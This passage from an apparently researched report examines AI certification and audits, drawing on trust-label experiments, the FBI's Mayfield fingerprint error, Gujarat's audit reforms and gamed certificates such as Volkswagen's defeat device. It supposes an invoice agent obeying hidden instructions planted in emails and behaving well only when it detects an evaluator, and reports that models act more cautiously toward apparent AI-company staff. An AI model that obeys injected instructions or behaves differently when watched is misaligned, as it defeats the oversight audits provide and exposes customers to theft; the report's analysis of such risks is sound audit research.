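The 12 interviews that accompanied the survey reveal more about overtrust. The study used a real label, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Eleven interviewees said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said this about the criteria for fair user interaction. Interviewees also noticed that the label did not include a measure of the AI's accuracy, and some worried that without one the label could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, although only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns.

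In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) compared separate groups of people, which avoids the problem of asking the same people twice. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI that screens applicants. Those who saw a certification label rated MyJob about 0.95 points higher on competence, on a seven-point scale, and about 0.84 higher on goodwill and integrity.

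A second study, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that listed the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust further, by about half a point. It gave no test results, so people trusted the system more without learning how well it had done. This suggests overtrust, though people do learn something from the list about what the assessors looked at.

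The third study recruited 846 people, mostly in Britain. The label again raised both kinds of trust, by similar amounts whether the stakes were high or low. It also made an unlabelled competitor seem less competent. People who saw the unlabelled AI alongside a labelled one rated its competence at 3.92, whereas people who saw no labels rated the same AI at 4.21. A company might therefore seek a certificate mainly because its rivals have one.

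The wording of that third study probably widened the gap. Participants read either that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI or that it "has not received a certification label". In real markets, vendors without a certificate don't mention that they lack one. MyJob was also fictional, so nobody can say how much trust it deserved. The three studies provide good evidence that labels can raise stated trust, but no evidence that labels raise it too far.

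WebTrust, an older seal on shopping websites, covered a seller's business and security practices, but research from 1999 found that it raised shoppers' expectations of the products themselves. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of the "expectation gap". A management-system certificate on an AI product's web page might similarly raise users' expectations of the product itself.

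### Experiments that found little or no effect

Tausch and colleagues got quite different results in their own experiment. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to entrust to a financial adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no quality check. A second got an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing body known for inspecting cars. A third got an AI adviser with *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. The fourth group got a human adviser.

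| Adviser | Trust before investing (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality check | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The €65,000 median is too weak a basis for Tausch and colleagues' speculation that proof might influence behaviour without people noticing. Differences between the three AI averages at least as large as these would arise by chance more than half the time, and a separate test based on ranks also found no significant difference. Stated trust barely changed either, and the small change was opposite to the expected direction.

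One reason the experiment found no effect may be the warning that came with the certification. People with the certified adviser read that TÜV had tested it, but also that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had verified the system and included no such warning. If the warning made the difference, that would be good news, because an issuer can easily add a sentence to a certificate. But the two experiments also differed in product, country and questions, so only a direct comparison could show whether it did. The experiment may also have found no effect because people did not care much about imaginary money.

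Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, likewise found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification seals, even though they understood that kind least.

If trust passes from the issuer to the product in this way, buyers could trust a weak test because a well-known body ran it. They can more easily judge whether they have heard of TÜV than whether 400 emails make a good sample. The same effect offers some protection, since a certificate from an unknown issuer may persuade nobody.

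Wischnewski and colleagues proposed another explanation, which Tausch and colleagues repeat: a seal can raise trust in a doubtful product but adds little once trust passes a certain level. The Swiss survey fits this, because the label helped most where trust was lowest. De Almeida and colleagues' third study fits less well, since the label worked about equally for job applications and music recommendations. Nobody has a theory that accounts for all these results.

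### A market with known bad systems

Researchers can only detect overtrust if they know how good the systems are. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of ten simulated AI systems whose accuracy they knew. They paid 330 people for correct answers in 30 rounds of judging skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each round, a person could answer alone or hand the decision to one of the systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and nobody told the participants how many.

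Some groups also saw an accuracy label for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because they did well on the test and badly in use. This is a false pass in miniature. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so it is possible to calculate when an average person should have used a high-scoring system:

| Bad systems in ten | High-scoring systems that were bad | How often a random high-scoring system was right | Decisions people handed to an AI |
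|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines people who saw the labels with people who did not, because the labels made no detectable difference to how often they used an AI. An average person should have used an AI every time in the best market and never in the worst. People actually used one 60% of the time in the best market and a third of the time in the worst. Similar groups of people therefore adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough, trusting AI too little in the best market and too much in the worst.

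The labels helped people choose between systems. They cut the odds of picking a bad one by about 91% in the best market, 60% in the middle one and 55% in the worst. Each person got about 1.2 more answers right per ten rounds in the best market and 0.8 more in the middle one, but gained nothing detectable in the worst.

This is substantial evidence in favour of imperfect certificates. A label that a third of bad systems can earn still made people better off in two of the three markets, and it did not lead them to use AI more often in the third. But the experiment made labels more informative than they may be in practice, because a low score always meant a bad system. A real AI product may lack a certificate because its maker is small or has not applied.

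Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, all correctly labeled, and still did not trust them the right amount. They could have been right 90% of the time by always using the good one, but they handed over only 58% of their decisions.

### What experience can and cannot correct

An experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations supports the idea that people lose trust in bad products once they have used them. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives average trust before use as 3.53 for a certified system and 3.19 for an uncertified one. Vigilance was slightly lower for the certified system, at 3.67 against 3.87. After people had used the system, the certificate had no direct effect on trust or vigilance, which then depended mostly on how reliable the system had been.

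The certificate still had some effect. People were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. But the certificate also improved one half of calibration by helping people follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often. The summary reports no similar gain in the other half, rejecting wrong advice.

The financial-adviser experiment also found that the adviser's results affected people's ratings more than its credentials did. At the end, half the participants learned that the adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3% a year. The first group rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the second at 3.42. This difference was much larger than any effect of the certificate or the proof. Participants had also read that market conditions were partly responsible for the returns,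 yet their ratings still reflected luck as well as the adviser's quality.

Experience can therefore mislead people when failures are rare. Suppose each customer of the invoice company receives one email a month with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys 2% of them. About 78% of customers will get through the first year without a theft. If the agent obeys only one in 10,000, about 99.9% will. That year will feel to them like good evidence that the agent is safe, and the success stories in the adviser experiment suggest that they will trust it more. The rest will lose money and stop trusting it, possibly too late.

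Customers could learn much more by combining their records. At the 2% rate, 1,000 customers who did this would expect to find about 240 thefts in the first year. But shared records cannot show a leak that nobody detects or a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

Users also learn little about a certificate from their experience with one product. In Erlei and colleagues' market, people got feedback after every round, but the systems changed each time, so they had to learn how many in the whole market were bad. Their estimates hardly improved over 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. A company that buys a handful of certified AI products a year would find it even harder to work out how often certified products are dangerous.

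Jurors are even worse off because they rarely get any feedback, so the public could keep trusting forensic science despite many mistakes.

### Professional buyers, insurers and regulators

These AI experiments all used members of the public, but the people who act on frontier AI audits will mostly be professionals. Tausch and colleagues suggest testing people who buy software for banks, since these buyers might understand how much assurance a proof provides. Koehler raises a similar question about trial judges and calls it open.

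Professionals could judge certificates better than the public, since they can ask for the full report and hire someone to read it. An insurer also sees claims from many customers, so it has a combined record that no single customer has. However, a professional may have reasons to rely on a certificate without believing it. A purchasing officer who buys a certified agent has a defence if something goes wrong, and a regulator with few technical staff may have no practical alternative. A survey would not identify these people as too trusting, but their reliance on the certificate could still leave a company exposed if it was given to an agent that should have failed.

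A better experiment would give purchasing officers, underwriters and regulators the same audit result in different forms: a badge, a short summary, or a full report that states its limits. The researchers would choose systems whose dangers they already knew, including some with rare but severe failures. They would ask participants how many of 1,000 such certified systems they expected to be dangerous, and which further checks they would drop.

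## Whether the checkers are independent and competent

A buyer who can't judge whether 400 emails make a good test can still ask who ran it. If the answer is "an independent auditor," the buyer still doesn't know who pays the auditor, who chose them, what they knew before starting, or who may publish the result. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. Even an auditor who is independent in all of them can be wrong, so competence has to be shown separately.

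### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The Spanish National Police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, describes what the FBI did with one of those prints.

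Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI Laboratory, marked features of the print and ran computer searches against the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. Green decided that the fourth candidate from the file of criminal arrests had left the print and, following normal practice, did not compare the print with the rest of that list. The candidate, whose name Green did not yet know, was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whom police had fingerprinted in 1985, when he was a teenager.

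FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Several other people also looked at the print or the paperwork over the next two months:

| Who looked | What they knew beforehand | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, first examiner | The print came from the Madrid investigation | Mayfield |
| John Massey, official verifier, with 35 years' experience | Green had declared a match | Mayfield |
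| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Green and Massey agreed | Mayfield, before doing a full examination of his own |
| Two colleagues, informally | One knew that Green was proud of the match | Both saw dissimilarities and ran out of time |
| Another unit chief, in a "peer review" | The report was finished | The format was correct |
| Kenneth Moses, the court's expert | The FBI had arrested Mayfield | Mayfield |
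| Spanish National Police | The FBI had named Mayfield | Not Mayfield, and later another man |

The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger. Green attributed this to a separate touch, possibly by somebody else. Wieners accepted the explanation, although he later said the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go".

FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing tying him to the bombings. On 13 April the FBI heard that the Spanish comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, its examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". On 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone whose testimony matters to a criminal case.

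The judge ordered prosecutors to give the print to an expert chosen by the defence. Mayfield's lawyers picked Moses from three names the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May Moses testified that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger, though he called the comparison "quite difficult". That day the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The police had found documents in his name at a flat where suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up.

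Mayfield went home on 20 May, but the FBI Laboratory took almost another month to agree with the Spanish police that the print was Daoud's. Two examiners wondered whether Mayfield had made the lower part of the print and Daoud the upper part. After working through the night of 23 May, four examiners declared the print of "no value", which ended the case against Mayfield without clearing him.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General traced the error mainly to the similarity of the two men's fingerprints. FBI examiners had identified Mayfield using points where a ridge ends or splits, and ten of those points later helped other examiners identify Daoud. A search of millions of fingerprints is very good at finding such lookalikes, and Daoud's prints were not in the database.

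After finding real similarities, the examiners began to see others that were not there, because they were using Mayfield's clear print to decide what to look for in the murky one. They also relied on minute details such as pores, none of which turned out to match Daoud's finger. Under the laboratory's own rule, a single difference without a valid explanation should have ruled out a match. The examiners had a plausible explanation for each difference, but together the explanations required too many coincidences.

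The investigators found no sign that the pressure of a terrorism case had caused the mistake. Green could not have known Mayfield's religion when he made the match. But the investigators thought Mayfield's religion and his work for a convicted terrorist had probably made the laboratory slower to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

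### Why so much agreement proved so little

Three FBI examiners and an outside expert had named the same man, probably because each one after Green knew what answer to expect. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened said this knowledge had "tainted" the verification.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General was less sure. Massey declined an interview, and the rules had not required him to write down his reasoning. The investigators gave weight to Moses's agreement because he was under no pressure to support a colleague. This is a good reason to doubt that workplace loyalty swayed him, but expectation could still have done so. He was reviewing an existing match to a single suspect, and the laboratory whose work he was checking had put Moses's name forward.

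Examiners can also make the same mistake without influencing each other, which was PCAST's objection to multiplying their error rates. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 comparisons of different people's prints, the prints are so alike that half of all examiners would declare a match, and that no examiner would get the other 999 wrong. A single examiner then makes a false identification once in 2,000 comparisons. If errors were independent, four examiners would all make a false identification in the same comparison once in 16 trillion. But because their errors all occur on the same similar pairs, they would do so once in 16,000, only 8 times less often than a single examiner.

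Hiding the first answer from the second examiner therefore solves only part of the problem. In the Madrid case, the new information was another man's fingerprints. Examiners can also resist an expected answer. FBI staff travelled to Madrid on 21 April to explain the match in detail, and the Spanish laboratory still rejected it.

In an AI audit, a second auditor would add much more by writing new attacks than by rerunning the first auditor's 400 emails.

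### Experiments on contextual bias

*Contextual bias* occurs when a judgement is influenced by information that should not affect it. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror, with Charlton and Péron, used the Mayfield case to test five experienced fingerprint examiners for this bias. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. The colleague then asked the examiner to ignore that and judge the prints alone. The examiners had agreed to take part in research at some point, but did not know that this was it. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer.

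The experiment had only five examiners and no control group, and examiners sometimes change their minds without prompting. In the FBI's retest of fingerprint examiners, they failed to repeat about 11% of their identifications. But at that rate, the chance of four or more of five examiners changing their minds is less than one in a thousand, so the story about Mayfield very probably had an effect.

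A second experiment used weaker and more ordinary information. For *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with a detail such as the suspect's confession or an alibi. The examiners changed 4 of their 24 earlier decisions when they had such a detail and 2 of 24 when they did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two changes made without such a detail show that some of what looks like bias is inconsistency.

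Other researchers got different results. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint examiners from London's Metropolitan Police the same poor print, with a report describing either a murder or a forgery. Some felt the report had affected them, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested verification directly by telling some examiners what a previous examiner had supposedly concluded. These examiners made fewer errors than the rest, because they became more cautious and reached fewer definite conclusions. Novices were more easily led into wrong answers.

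Unlike Dror's first five participants, these volunteers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious. Together, the experiments are good evidence that context can change an expert's answer on a difficult comparison, but they do not show how often it causes a false identification in casework.

Experts also disagree about which information is irrelevant. In a 2021 experiment, Dror and colleagues asked 133 forensic pathologists to classify the death of a young child. Some read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, while others read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. The first group was more likely to call the death a homicide. Many pathologists objected that who was caring for a child is a legitimate clue to how the child died, and that the experiment could not separate the effect of race from the effect of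 the carer because it changed both at once.

An AI evaluator must also separate useful context from harmful context. Someone testing the invoice agent needs to know its version, settings and purpose, but not that the company's own team has already passed it or that the launch is on Monday. A colleague who scores the agent's responses can often do so without knowing whose product it is.

### What accreditation and proficiency tests check

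The FBI Laboratory had been accredited since 1998. Its accreditor used documents from the laboratory and periodic visits to check that management, staff, procedures, equipment and facilities met minimum standards. Every fingerprint examiner also had to get a perfect score on a yearly proficiency test. None of this prevented the Mayfield error. No accreditor can recheck every case, but people easily forget that accreditation does not measure how often a laboratory is right.

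An accredited laboratory can go badly wrong, as the District of Columbia's did. In 2012 the city moved its forensic work from the police department to a new agency, the Department of Forensic Sciences. The National Academy of Sciences had recommended in 2009 that laboratories be independent of the police and prosecutors. The new agency's firearms examiners later concluded that one gun had fired cartridge cases from two killings in 2015. Prosecutors sent the evidence to outside examiners, who concluded that two guns had fired them.

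When the laboratory looked again, managers interfered with its examiners' results, according to a review that prosecutors commissioned and that became public in March 2021. The accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, suspended the laboratory's accreditation that April, saying it had deliberately concealed information from the board's assessors. The laboratory lost its accreditation, stopped its casework, and did not regain any accreditation for more than two years.

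Losing its accreditation shut the laboratory, but the accreditor acted only after somebody else had paid to have the cartridge cases compared again. The agency's independence from the police did not help much either, because its managers had their own reasons to hide a mistake.

Critics say that the proficiency tests meant to reveal weak examiners are too easy. At a 2002 hearing on fingerprint evidence, Allan Bayle, a former Scotland Yard examiner, said his colleagues would have laughed at the FBI's tests. PCAST quotes the president of the test supplier Collaborative Testing Services as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". Laboratories choose and buy the tests, so a company that made them much harder might lose customers.

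Error rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. Koehler and Liu reported in 2021 on a proficiency test in China that included two pairs of very similar prints from different people, the kind of lookalike that misled the FBI. The false-identification rates were 15.9% on one pair and 28.1% on the other. An examiner with a perfect record on ordinary tests could still be quite likely to fail on pairs like these.

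Easy tests are a legitimate way to confirm that an examiner has mastered the basics, but Collaborative Testing Services warns against treating its test results as error rates. Another weakness is that examiners usually know when they are being tested, although the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes disguised tests into ordinary casework.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay an auditor comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, but the written rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed the right degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

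*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that control plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

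- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

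The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors, to see how honestly they reported. In 29% of those audits, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' work under the two sets and still found the improvement, so it did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The same firm reported more truthfully when the plant could not choose it or set its fee and when someone might check its readings.

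A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Honest audits probably achieved this partly because the regulator acted on them. It often punished serious violations and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

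A pollution reading is also easier to check than an AI evaluation. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. Someone who reruns the 400 emails can tell whether the first auditor lied about the result, but not whether the emails were a good test. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, whereas frontier AI has few qualified evaluators and few developers to audit.

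### Who will check frontier AI

The White House accord commits six companies to outside assessment, but it does not specify who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope or assess controls it helped to design.

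Avani Desai runs Schellman, whose compliance arm certified Anthropic's management system, and the article discloses that the firm sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter entry rules would suit an established firm. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also from the audit trade, argues for rules to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' businesses would benefit from what they propose, but Gujarat's prices suggest that undercutting is a real danger.

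Gujarat also suggests that such rules may not be enough. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of auditors' work. Gujarat already had qualifications, licences and rotation when more than a quarter of audits contained false passes. Of these proposals, independent review is closest to what worked there, if the reviewer repeats some of the tests instead of only reading the file. Neither the proposals nor the Illinois law would stop a developer from choosing and paying its auditor, and under the Illinois law the auditor would depend on that developer to be hired again the next year.

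In an essay on 12 September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed instead that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify that any slowdown was real. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

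This would address one of the main weaknesses of current audits, that outsiders see too little. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents alone are of little use and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he also fears that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

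Chiodo's two points conflict, since auditors can't question staff for months without getting to know them. Rotating the evaluators might help, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. It might be better to let evaluators work inside the company while somebody outside controls their pay and their next assignment. Friendship would still be a risk, but the evaluators' income would not depend on the company's goodwill.

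The right to publish would also be limited, because Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo goes too far in thinking that any such power defeats the purpose, because a full account of how to bypass a model's safeguards could help criminals. Edwards's objection is stronger. She expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. "Proprietary" could cover almost anything about how a model works, and under Amodei's proposal the company would apparently make those decisions itself.

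The model may also treat insiders differently. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they seemed to be talking to, even when the task was the same. The average effect was small, but models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Evaluators who work inside a company, using its accounts and tools, could therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

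Finding enough competent people may be the hardest part. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Developers want to hire the same specialists and can presumably pay them more. According to Desai, existing technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers work, and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies a person to assess a whole AI system.

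A government laboratory would not depend on developers for its fees, but it would answer to the government. The main American one is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, known until recently as CAISI and now as CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two anonymous former officials who say that officials there were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

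The US government's AI-testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has had no permanent director for months. It has also stopped publishing its research, so buyers cannot learn from its tests, however good they are. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order.

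In July 2026 six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for developers of the most powerful models. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. The department would therefore decide who is competent, a job the accord gives to no one. But it also houses the testing centre, so the same political pressure could reach the private auditors through their accreditation.

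## How certificates are gamed

Even an honest and competent auditor can certify a bad product if the company controls what the auditor sees. A company can game a certificate without lying, by picking an undemanding one or by preparing its product only for the test.

### The motive

Reputation badges are worth money to sellers. A study announced by the University of Iowa (2020) found that keeping a badge raised an online seller's later sales by 9.28%, while losing one cut them by 7.97%. On eBay, sellers with the "Top Rated" badge got prices about 1.5% higher than other sellers for the same product in the same week.

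A company earns money from a badge based on what buyers believe it means, but only has to spend enough to pass the checks that are done. Suppose a real repair to the invoice agent would cost $300,000, and training it to resist only the 400 test emails would cost $20,000. If exposure would cost the company $1 million, cheating is cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 28%. The chance could be much lower for a failure that customers rarely notice.

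If buyers trusted the badge only as much as a check on 400 emails justifies, they would pay little extra for it, and the company would have less reason to spend money on either gaming the check or making repairs. The extra money buyers pay out of unwarranted trust therefore helps fund gaming. It can also fund real repairs, if the check is good enough that a repair is the cheapest way to pass.

### Who applies: TRUSTe

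The simplest way to game a certificate is to find one that bad companies can get. TRUSTe, for example, sold privacy seals that websites displayed on sign-up and checkout pages. Sites largely certified their own practices, and TRUSTe relied on users' complaints to learn about violations.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared popular websites that had trust seals with those that didn't, about half a million sites in all. The data on how the sites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

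| Sites, January 2006 | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with the TRUSTe seal behaved well, but they were more than twice as likely as other sites to behave badly. Economists call this *adverse selection*, where the people keenest to take up an offer are the ones the offerer least wants. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise trust in a site only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal didn't meet this condition. It was held by 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

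TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Those changes may have improved privacy, but they don't show that certified sites ended up better than uncertified ones. Edelman also reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

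A better defence is that the seal and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and set no limit on adware or the amount of email a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Sites that collect personal data may also have more use for a privacy seal and more ways to annoy people. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, checked this by comparing only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads. The difference remained, though the evidence for it was weaker. Many visitors probably read the seal as a guide to a site's general conduct, and the study is good evidence that it was a poor one. The study is weaker evidence that bad sites sought the seal to deceive people.

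BBBOnLine, a Better Business Bureau programme that examined applicants more closely, has a much better result in the table, but that result is based on only three bad sites. If its members had been no better than average, there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad sites among them. The programme was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

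Edelman suggests that buyers kept trusting the TRUSTe seal because they learned slowly, and had formed their view of it from the good companies that joined first. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, while 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Similarly, well-known AI developers could join a certification scheme early and give its certificate a good reputation, which would then be most useful to companies that had no good reputation of their own.

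### What gets examined: New York's hiring audits

A law can prevent this by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has done for large developers. But companies may still be able to influence whether the law covers them and which results the public sees.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain software to select job applicants must have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the result and tell applicants about the software. For each group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination law, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with ratios far below that can still comply as long as it publishes them.

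For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these audit reports and notices to applicants on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some had no job openings in the city, some may have used no such software, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same program in slightly different ways and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. The study's title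 refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit the law required and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The published reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were small, which the city's rules allow.

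Selective publication can produce this pattern even if every audit is accurate. Suppose auditors examine 200 tools and half fall short. If employers post every favourable report but only one in twenty of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 100 good reports and 5 bad ones. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish a bad ratio, because it could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

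City officials did little to make it risky for companies to stay silent. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one potential breach, where the state's auditors found 17. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find under the law, a total of only 116.

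The Illinois law should be harder to avoid, because revenue and computing power are easier to check than how heavily a manager relies on a score. But developers still write the framework that the auditor holds them to.

### Good behaviour for the test: Volkswagen

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and the company admitted to the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

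The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, and repeating their test would have given the same result. The invoice company could similarly have its agent refuse all unusual payments whenever the mail comes from the evaluator's account. A second evaluator would catch this only if the agent could not tell the test from ordinary work.

### Fabricated evidence: the Delve allegations

A company can also game a certificate by faking the records that the auditor reads. In 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents, of doing this on a large scale. The post, *Delve*, alleges that the firm gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened. It also alleges that the firm wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that supposedly independent auditors signed them.

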